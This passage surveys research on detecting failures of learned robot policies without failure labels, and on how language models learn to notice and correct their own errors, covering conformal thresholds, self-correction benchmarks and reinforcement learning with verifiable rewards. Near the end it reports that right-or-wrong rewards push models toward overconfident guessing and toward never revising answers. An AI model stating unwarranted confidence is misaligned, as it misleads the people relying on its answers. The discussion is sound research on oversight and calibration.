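Detectors trained without correction labels rely on indirect signs of error. The scene may look unlike anything in the successful runs, as in ThriftyDAgger's novelty score, or the robot's plans may differ widely from one another or keep changing. Recent versions suit policies that plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. The policy stays fixed while the detector monitors it.

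### Two warning signs and one alarm

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that runs at each planning step and needs no failed runs.

1. It scores how unfamiliar the scene is. Two small neural networks read the policy's own compressed version of the camera image. The first has random weights that never change, and the second has learned to reproduce the first one's output on successful runs. Their outputs nearly match on familiar scenes and drift apart on new ones, so the distance between them serves as the score.
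2. It scores how scattered the robot's plans are. The policy is partly random, so FIPER draws a batch of plans for the same moment, sorts the predicted positions into bins and computes the entropy, which is low if the plans share a few bins and high if they spread over many.
3. It adds up each score over the most recent planning steps, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.
4. It compares each sum with a threshold and raises the alarm only if both sums are too high.

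Entropy works better here than variance. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may plan each route half the time. The variance of its plans is then large even though both routes are good, while the entropy stays low because the plans fall into two tight groups.

The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a method that turns past scores into a limit on false alarms. Suppose a developer has 50 successful runs and notes the highest score in each. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. If the developer puts the threshold at the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, the new run exceeds it only by landing in one of the top five places, which has a chance of 5/51, or just under 10%. In general, for $M$ runs and a permitted false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the score in position

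$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

Römer and colleagues had 50 successful runs for each of their three simulated tasks, but only ten for each of the two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. With ten runs, the strictest limit the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms under familiar conditions. It does not ensure that the alarm catches any minimum share of failures, because it was calculated without failure data. Römer and colleagues point out that guaranteeing such a minimum would require that data.

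They tried three kinds of threshold and an alarm that needs only one of the two signs. The figures are averages over the five tasks and over permitted false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Varies over the run, conformal | 72% | 16% |
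| Both scores are high | Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 100% | 95% |
| Either score is high | Varies over the run, conformal | 98% | 82% |
| Either score is high | Constant, conformal | 93% | 57% |

FIPER's main results use the first row, where the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. Even the conformal thresholds produced more false alarms than the permitted 1% to 10%, probably because many test scenes deliberately differed from the calibration runs, with blocks of other sizes or a rope that bent differently.

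If the rates in the first row applied to the metal-parts arm, where 500 of 10,000 attempts would fail, the detector would catch 455 failures and raise 3,325 false alarms, so only 12% of its alarms would be real. With the conformal threshold in the second row, 19% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 140 failures.

FIPER also relies partly on failure labels. Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the number of planning steps to sum over based on what worked best across their test tasks, and that choice requires knowing which runs failed.

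### Checking whether the task is getting anywhere

A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for instance by stalling or by putting an object firmly in the wrong place. Agia's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called Sentinel that handles such failures separately.

Its first part, STAC, checks whether successive plans are consistent where they overlap in time. At each step, it samples many plans and measures how far their distribution has moved since the previous step. It adds up these changes over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. The second part gives a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, a video of the run, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model outputs "ok" or "failure". An alarm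 from either part stops the robot.

STAC alone detected 44% of failures in which the robot behaved consistently but made no progress. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93% but also increased false alarms by 7%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

Sentinel can stop on either alarm because each of its parts raises fairly few false alarms on successful runs. FIPER's two scores raise more, so it needs both to agree. However, part of Sentinel's result doesn't come from the robot policy's own signals. Its progress check uses a vision-language model to compare the video with a written description of success, much as a human overseer would.

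Some of the detections may also depend on how long a run lasts. A failing robot usually runs until the time limit, while a successful one finishes early, so any score that accumulates over a run tends to end higher in failures. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores detect failures mainly by their length, and therefore late. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning claims, cites a case from the RESCUE study in which a count of planning steps alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

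### Comparisons with detectors trained on failures

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested the label-free approach broadly. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, combines any score learned from successful runs with a conformal threshold that varies over time. The best-performing score came from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar observations produce noise that is too large, and its size serves as the warning signal. Using the best score in each setting, the framework averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, where 50% is chance. These averages somewhat overstate the performance to expect in practice, because a developer without failure labels wouldn't know which score to pick.

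*SAFE* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains on failures. It works with vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network reads the policy's internal activations and outputs a failure score. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one, so people only have to mark how each run ended. In simulation, the comparison cuts all runs of a task to the length of the shortest, so that elapsed time gives no advantage.

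Across four simulated test sets, the simpler version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. A label-free score, the variation among ten sampled actions, averaged 0.71 on both. The labels therefore helped, but less on new tasks, where a label-free score did best in two of the four test sets.

The drop was much larger on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. SAFE fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. A fast version of STAC that uses one sampled plan per step scored 0.45 and 0.38, both worse than guessing. The labels for this test came from 30 failed runs per task. These runs all continued to the end, but a reliable overseer would have stopped most of them early.

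That comparison also includes FAIL-Detect's noise score, but the researchers retrained it on failures as well as successes, so it can't represent label-free detectors. Its AUROC in simulation still fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones, which shows that failure data doesn't make every detector generalize to new tasks.

A later comparison by Park, Li and colleagues (2026), *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, separates the two sides more clearly. They tested four methods that only sample actions repeatedly, including STAC and FIPER's action score used alone, and two that learn from the outcomes of whole runs, SAFE and their own detector, Hide-and-Seek. Hide-and-Seek doesn't treat every step of a failed run as a failure. One rule requires only that the most suspicious moment of a failed run score higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one, and a second separates the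 scores before and after the sharpest rise. The table gives balanced accuracy in simulation, on familiar tasks and then on new ones.

| Detector | Trained on failures? | OpenVLA policy | π0 policy | π0.5 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | 66.5%, 62.4% | 61.9%, 49.0% | 61.5%, 59.1% |
| FIPER's action score alone | No | 60.7%, 60.4% | 67.2%, 60.9% | 59.6%, 59.1% |
| Best of the four sampling methods | No | 66.5%, 67.1% | 69.1%, 73.2% | 62.9%, 59.1% |
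| SAFE (simpler version) | Yes | 82.3%, 77.5% | 87.0%, 80.1% | 78.8%, 64.1% |
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | 85.2%, 83.4% | 88.5%, 89.2% | 85.6%, 71.3% |

SAFE beat the best sampling method by 16 to 18 points on familiar tasks, but by only 5 to 10 points on new ones. Hide-and-Seek kept a lead of 12 to 16 points on new tasks, so part of SAFE's weakness there seems to come from how it uses its labels. The full FIPER, with its check for unfamiliar scenes, might have done better than its action score alone.

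Label-free scores are also erratic. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared several on real robots using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches failures with few false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With the same policy, STAC scored 0.98 on a task with cups and 0.18 on a task with a drawer. FIPER's action score reached 0.89 on the same drawer runs, but 0.31 when a different policy did the drawer task. A developer with no marked failures can't tell in advance which of these cases applies.

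### Repeated answers and marked answers in language models

Language models allow the same two approaches. The label-free one asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. If a share $p_k$ of the answers has meaning $k$, the disagreement is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the year of a treaty. If five answers give one year, three another and two a third, the entropy $H$ of the answers is about 1.03 nats. If all ten give the same year, $H$ is 0, whether or not that year is right.

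The other approach trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, using answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Once trained, the classifier can judge a single answer, while the disagreement score needs many. SAFE adapts such classifiers to robots and compares them with label-free scores taken from language models. Grouping ten sampled actions into clusters and taking the entropy, much as in the treaty example, gave an average AUROC of 0.69 on both familiar and new tasks. SAFE averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. Scores based on the probability of each output token did worse than the entropy score, some no better than chance. The robot policies share much of their architecture with language models, but a missed grasp is a different kind of error from a false statement, so these results may not apply to language models.

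*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found no such advantage for labels. It tested language models with 8 billion parameters working as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks in several steps. A classifier trained on the activations from 144 failed and 21 successful runs scored 0.793 for detection. Three label-free signals, weighted equally, scored about 0.859, and using labels to tune the weights added only 0.003.

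This is weaker evidence against labels than it looks. The classifier had 4,096 activation values per run but only 21 successes to learn from, too few to find a boundary that works on other runs. The tuned combination could use labels only to reweight existing signals, so it did not test whether labels would help find new ones. The result still suggests that a few dozen labeled outcomes can be less useful than a good label-free signal.

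### Errors that look normal

All the label-free scores measure how unusual something is, and they go wrong in two ways. The first is treating harmless novelty as failure. In one of Agia's simulated tests, two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded 41% of the time. The three detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successes each raised a false alarm on every successful run. STAC, which checks the robots' plans instead, did so on only 7%.

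Xu and colleagues saw the same problem when a towel-folding robot started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula. Several scores flagged nearly every attempt when their thresholds came from ordinary runs. Thresholds from successful runs in the new setting helped, but someone must first establish that those runs succeeded. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) makes the same criticism of FAIL-Detect and adds a vision-language model to separate harmless oddities from real failures, which brings in outside judgement, as Sentinel's progress check does.

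Label-free detectors can fail in a second way, by missing errors that look normal. The clearest case is in *FailureSpot*, where Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a detector without human labels to treat inconsistent plans and unusually small or large movements as signs of failure. The policy π0 often fails by missing an object and then repeating the same grasp, so its plans stay consistent while it fails. On new tasks, two versions of the detector identified π0's failing moments with AUROCs of 0.31 and 0.42, both worse than chance. The same signals gave AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.76 for π0-FAST, a related policy that tends to swing its arm about when it fails.

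A score of 0.31 contains information, since reversing it would give 0.69. But without marked failures, a developer can't know that the score needs reversing for one policy and not for the other.

Ma and colleagues then had people mark the failing moments in a sample of no more than about two dozen runs. A detector trained on such a sample alone reached 0.62 on new tasks with π0. Training first on the unlabelled signals and then on the sample raised this to 0.78, and having people label the runs the detector was least certain about raised it to 0.91. The signals that had misled the detector on their own became useful when combined with a few labels. This wasn't enough for every detector, though, since the full method reached only 0.63 with OpenVLA.

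Some errors thus need a label or another outside standard before any detector can find them:

- confident errors in familiar situations, such as the centred grips on oily parts or the wrong year that a language model gives ten times out of ten;
- mistakes copied from the demonstrations, because the successful runs that define "normal" contain them too;
- errors whose warning sign points the opposite way from what the developer assumed, as with π0's steady plans.

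Estimating a calibrated probability of failure also requires labels. A conformal threshold limits how often successful runs set off an alarm, but the risk of failure after an alarm could still be 10% or 90%.

Even a label-free detector can suffer if the overseer repairs errors silently, because setting it up requires knowing which runs truly succeeded. Suppose the metal-parts arm has a perfect unfamiliarity score, with all 500 attempts the operator rescued scoring higher than the 9,500 sound ones. If the log records all 10,000 attempts as successes and the developer allows false alarms on 1% of them, the detector will flag only the 100 highest-scoring attempts. All 100 are rescued attempts, so the detector would catch 20% of such failures. If the log marked the interventions, the developer could exclude those attempts when setting the threshold, and the same score would catch all such failures.

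Marking when an operator intervened doesn't fully make up for the data lost by stopping a failing attempt early. In the robot tests of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the operator ended failing attempts soon after they went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames, or about two seconds, came after the failure began. To check whether the small number of attempts was limiting their monitor, the researchers cut a simulated data set down to the same size. They concluded that the difference between the robot and simulated results came from how much of each failure the data recorded.

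## Language models trained on clean text and on text that shows corrections

Most of the text that language models learn from doesn't show how it was corrected. An author who notices a mistake in a draft usually deletes it, so the published version contains neither the mistake nor any sign that the author noticed it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest that this may be why models rarely correct themselves in the middle of an answer.

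In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on good answers to users' questions. Both stages normally train the model to copy its data, as behavioural cloning does. If every answer in the data is right, the model gets no examples of anyone noticing an error, much as in case (b) of the robot-arm example.

The parallel isn't exact, because web text is not completely clean. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models trained on ordinary web text got better at pointing out their own errors as pretraining went on. It also found that on one code-reasoning task, the models could point out their errors well before they could fix them.

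A model might leave its own mistake uncorrected for any of three reasons:

- **Missing knowledge:** the model can't tell that the answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.
- **Missing habit:** the model could tell if it checked, but it doesn't check what it has just written.
- **Missing practice on its own errors:** the model has learned to notice the mistakes in its training examples, but not the ones it makes itself.

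The remedies differ. A few thousand examples of checking might supply a habit, but they won't teach a model facts it doesn't have.

### Error signals in a model that never saw an error

Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on maths problems generated by a program, so that they could control exactly what was in the training data. A typical problem gives linked statements about backpacks and film studios in several schools and asks how many backpacks one school has. Each step of the solution calculates one quantity, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the others it depends on.

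In the first experiment, the researchers trained the models only on correct solutions. They then trained a small classifier to judge, from a model's internal state just after it had named the next quantity, whether the model had everything it needed to work out that quantity. The classifier was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it recognised a model's first mistake in a solution only about 60% of the time.

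The 99% result counts against the strongest pessimistic prediction. To solve these problems, a model has to track which quantities are ready, and the same information reveals many errors. The classifier still needed labels from the problem generator to read that information. The drop to 60% shows that a model's own errors are harder to detect. A model probably makes this mistake when its internal state wrongly marks a quantity as ready, and the classifier has to rely on that same state.

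Ye and colleagues also used the classifier to correct the model. Whenever it flagged a mistake, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and tried again, up to ten times per solution. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Replacing the classifier with a perfect detector raised accuracy much more.

In the second experiment, the researchers put mistakes into the pretraining text. Before each step of a solution, the program inserted a wrong step with a fixed probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so models trained on more mistakes were trained on fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the test problems discussed below needed 23.

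| Chance of an inserted mistake | Accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|
| 0% (clean text) | 77.7% |
| 5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 93.6% |

Leaving the wrong steps out of the loss, so that the model never learned to produce them, raised the last figure slightly, to 94.8%. Models trained with a 20% chance of inserted mistakes still rarely went back to correct a step, doing so fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. They went back more often in solutions that ended up wrong, so the number of retries might help flag wrong answers, although the researchers didn't test this.

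The timing of the corrections mattered. Ye and colleagues pretrained a model on clean text, then fine-tuned it on the same mistakes and corrections with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. This model was less accurate than one pretrained on the mistakes and corrections. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but only with about as much data as pretraining. In this setting, a light adjustment was enough for a model to detect errors but not to correct them.

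### Planted errors and the habit of checking

A test of whether a model lacks the habit of correcting itself has to use errors that the model can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; later revised) uses the same question and the same error in two conditions. In one, the user's message contains the wrong answer or faulty solution, and the model replies. In the other, the error appears at the start of the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

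For example, one model was given the question "What is 1 + 1?" with the answer 3. It explained that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the 3 was in its own reply.

The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed;
- 1,313 school maths problems with a mistake that another language model inserted into the solution;
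- 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had really made.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}},$$

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, recovered from 65.2% of the school maths errors in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own reply, which gives a blind spot of 97%. A model that does equally badly in both positions has a blind spot of zero, so the measure leaves out errors that the model can't correct in either.

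Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy, including in a third condition where Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Set of errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
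| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This is strong evidence that the models already had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but did not use it by default.

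To find out where the habit might come from, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in fine-tuning data. In five ordinary data sets, the median answer contained none, and even an answer at the 95th percentile contained only one. In two sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median answers contained 30 and 170. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which accounts for some of the difference, and a word like "However" doesn't always introduce a correction.

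Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, yet the model improved on both sets of maths errors, which suggests it learned a general habit. Part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on errors in the user's message, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for school maths. But most of it came from higher accuracy on errors in the model's own reply, which rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

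This success seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that the same light form of fine-tuning failed to teach correction. One likely reason is that Llama had already learned something about correcting errors from pretraining on broad, messy text, whereas Ye and colleagues' model had been trained only on perfect solutions.

Tsui also looked for the habit inside two of the models. The average difference between a model's internal activations when an error is in the user's message and when it is in the model's own reply gives a direction that represents whose turn the error belongs to. Shifting Llama's activations along this direction, towards the user's side, raised the rate at which it recovered from school maths errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it probably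 works in some other way.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Their training differs in several ways, often including reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, so this result alone can't show that examples of correction are responsible.

### The models' natural errors

The 64.5% figure was measured on planted errors. The real mistakes in the harder maths set were also planted, since they came from other models. Tsui chose planted errors because a model that fails to correct a natural error may lack either the knowledge to correct it or the habit of correcting. But a detector that has to work without an overseer will encounter natural errors.

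Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made themselves on maths and factual questions and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these errors into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Each percentage is based on 76 to 274 errors.

When planted errors appeared in the user's message, the 14 models corrected 62% to 91% of them. About nine in ten natural errors went uncorrected even when they looked like someone else's. A missing habit therefore explains most of the failures on planted errors, but the evidence establishes it for only a small share of the natural ones.

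Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had enough knowledge to catch. The hardest problems lower the figures. Without two sets of olympiad-level problems, the range for maths errors from one of the two sources rises from 6–10% to 10–13%. The models also had to reach the right answer, so errors they detected but couldn't fix counted as misses.

A low correction rate is weak evidence of a low detection rate, because models often fail to fix errors even when they are told about them. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers were wrong and gave them comments from a second model that had the correct answer. After as many as ten attempts, the models still fell short of the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the best models fell 15% to 25%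 short. They found that most of the remaining errors came from models not using clear and accurate comments.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures how well models detect, locate and correct errors. In it, two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors that remain are "deeper" and harder for them to correct. Three models are too few to establish this, but if it is true, missing knowledge would account for a growing share of errors as models improve.

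Tsui's benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every item contains an error. A model that changed its answer whenever it saw "Wait" would do well on the benchmark, but in use it would also abandon right answers.

### Practice on fixed examples of correction

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024), measured both sides of this trade-off by having a model answer maths problems twice. Before the second attempt, the model was told that its first answer might contain an error, but not whether it did. Without training in self-correction, the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse the second time. It corrected 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

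The researchers first tried training the model on examples of correction. They built a fixed set of examples from wrong and right answers that the original model had produced. The STaR method kept only conversations in which the model had successfully revised a wrong answer, while Pair-SFT paired each wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They compared both with their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on answers the model produces as it trains.

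| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Pair-SFT mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. To see why it didn't fix more errors, Kumar and colleagues tested the model during training. It got better at correcting errors in a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting errors in its own new first attempts. Training changes the model and therefore the mistakes it makes, which is the same covariate shift that affects behavioural cloning.

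The same gap appeared in programming. After Pair-SFT, the model could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points between the first and second attempts. A model trained with SCoRe repaired about as many of the other model's programs (60.6%), and its accuracy on its own programs rose by 12.2 points between attempts.

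Practice on the model's own answers wasn't enough by itself. A model can earn the full reward by giving the best first answer it can and never changing it, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced roughly that behaviour. SCoRe discourages it in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's answers. The second trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

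$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns extra reward, spoiling a right one costs the same amount, and leaving an answer alone earns no bonus. To do well, the model has to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The results suggest that the model trained with SCoRe learned, to some extent, to recognise its wrong answers. It spoiled fewer right answers and fixed more wrong ones, whereas a model that had simply become reluctant to change its answers would have fixed fewer. Still, 85% of its wrong first answers stayed wrong, and Kumar and colleagues didn't measure how many of those it had recognised as wrong.

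Fixed examples might have failed because they covered too few of the model's natural mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models that learned four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. The researchers studied the mistakes such models make and wrote a program to imitate them. In a fifth of the training solutions, the program inserted one to four errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

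For multiplication, the program reproduced more than 95% of a sample of natural errors digit for digit when given 10,000 tries at each. Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after their first error and let the trained models continue. The program had inserted some of these errors, and the others were natural errors made by a twin of each model that had trained only on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Recognised inserted errors | Recognised natural errors |
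|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 corrected only 40% of the natural multiplication errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. The training also did little to improve overall accuracy, except on Sudoku, where two of the models gained about 10%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as the error itself. The program puts mistakes at random places, while a model makes them where the preceding steps make them likely. A model can therefore learn to spot a wrong number that looks out of place but miss the same number where it seems to fit. The test has two weaknesses. The natural errors came from a twin rather than the model itself, and the researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, although the largest drop was in Sudoku.

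By contrast, the errors that Ye and colleagues inserted produced large gains. These errors appeared throughout pretraining, and they were more useful because almost all the natural mistakes in the problems were of one kind. For broader tasks, the results of SCoRe and of Wu and colleagues favour lack of practice as an explanation. They also imply that an overseer's corrections are most valuable when they address the learner's current errors, as takeovers do.

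### Learning to predict a teacher's comments

An overseer's explanation of an error can serve as training data. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) traces this idea to dialogue systems from 2016 that learned to predict a teacher's response to their answers. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) applied it to current language models in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the most direct test so far of whether reliable correction can teach a language model to criticise itself.

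Their training takes the form of a conversation between a student and a teacher.

1. The student attempts a problem, and an automatic checker marks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the student receives a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher comments on the mistake without giving away the answer, and the student tries again.
4. If the student reaches the maximum number of attempts without success, the reward is zero.

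The teacher can be the same model as the student. Its only advantage is access to the reference solution or to the results of tests on the student's program. In a check of such conversations, the teacher revealed the answer in about 0.3% of cases.

Klissarov and colleagues first measured how well student models learned to use a teacher's comments. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths conversations and compared the result with the original model and with a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. All the tests came from fields other than maths and included a teacher.

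| Test with a teacher | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The model trained on conversations also scored about 5 points higher on average across ten tasks without a teacher, such as poker, Wordle and solving a maze. In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 12B, training on problems and their solutions improved first attempts as much as training on conversations did, but the version trained on conversations gained a larger lead with each round of comments. These results show that the student makes better use of correction, but they don't show that it needs less.

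A further experiment tested the student without the teacher. During training, the student also learned to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the reference solution, so it had to work out what was wrong from the failed attempt alone. At test time, it commented on its own attempts and revised them. Klissarov and colleagues report that this significantly improved its performance, and that it did better than a student with a real teacher who had the solution. They identify learning to predict the comments as the key to the gain, and they show the gain in a graph without giving figures in the text.

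In this design, the checker catches every error and the student still learns to criticise itself, which matches the optimistic prediction. This is possible because the student completes its wrong answer before anyone intervenes, which is harmless in a maths exercise, and because the record keeps the student's own error together with an explanation. The design is a richer version of case (a), in which the operator logs every failure.

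The result doesn't establish that the student can detect its own errors. The teacher comments only on wrong answers, so the training conversations contain no comment that approves a right one. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly might criticize every answer it wrote. The result also measures only the share of problems solved, which can rise because the student tries something different. Klissarov and colleagues found that the original model often repeated the same wrong answer, so changing its answers more often could explain part of the gain. A developer could test error detection directly by giving the student a mixture of its own right and wrong answers and computing an AUROC for how well its criticisms separate the two.

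In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to train a model on comments about its attempts. In feedback modelling, the model learns to predict the comment on its failed attempt. In self-distillation, it revises its answer using the comment, then learns to produce good revisions on the first attempt. Self-distillation resembles a silent repair because the text the model learns to write contains neither the failed attempt nor the comment.

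Both methods beat standard reinforcement learning on puzzles, competition maths and creative writing when the models received no comments at test time. A model can therefore learn from either kind of record to perform better on its own. But only feedback modelling trains it to write criticisms. Song and colleagues also use these criticisms at test time to let the model revise its answers without a teacher.

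## How automatic grading changes a language model's confidence and self-checking

Nearly all reinforcement learning on maths and programming gives the model a single mark for each finished answer, called a verifiable reward. An automatic checker compares the answer with a reference or runs the program through a set of tests, and the model earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This mark contains much less information than a teacher's comment, which describes what went wrong.

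Training with verifiable rewards is a nearly ideal test of the optimistic prediction. As in the conversations between student and teacher, the checker marks almost every error and does so only after the model has finished its answer, so no outcome is censored. If accurate marks were enough to teach self-monitoring, models trained this way should be good at recognising their own mistakes.

### Why a right-or-wrong mark gives no reason to express doubt

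Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a chance $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

This formula doesn't include confidence, so a given answer earns the same reward whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence. Declining to answer earns 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 more on average than "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this reward encourages overconfident guessing.

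A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score higher on average than guessing. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75.

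It also matters how the mark reaches the model. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. The checker's verdict thus changes what the model writes, but the model never has to predict the verdict. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero, so questions that the model always gets wrong have no effect.

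### Confidence before and after training

Language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. For pretrained models that answered briefly, this confidence matched the success rate well. They think this follows from the pretraining objective. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability reduces its prediction error, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, often with a reward for answers that people prefer. That reward doesn't directly penalise a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.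 Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration. Reasoning at length before answering also broke it, even in models that had only been pretrained.

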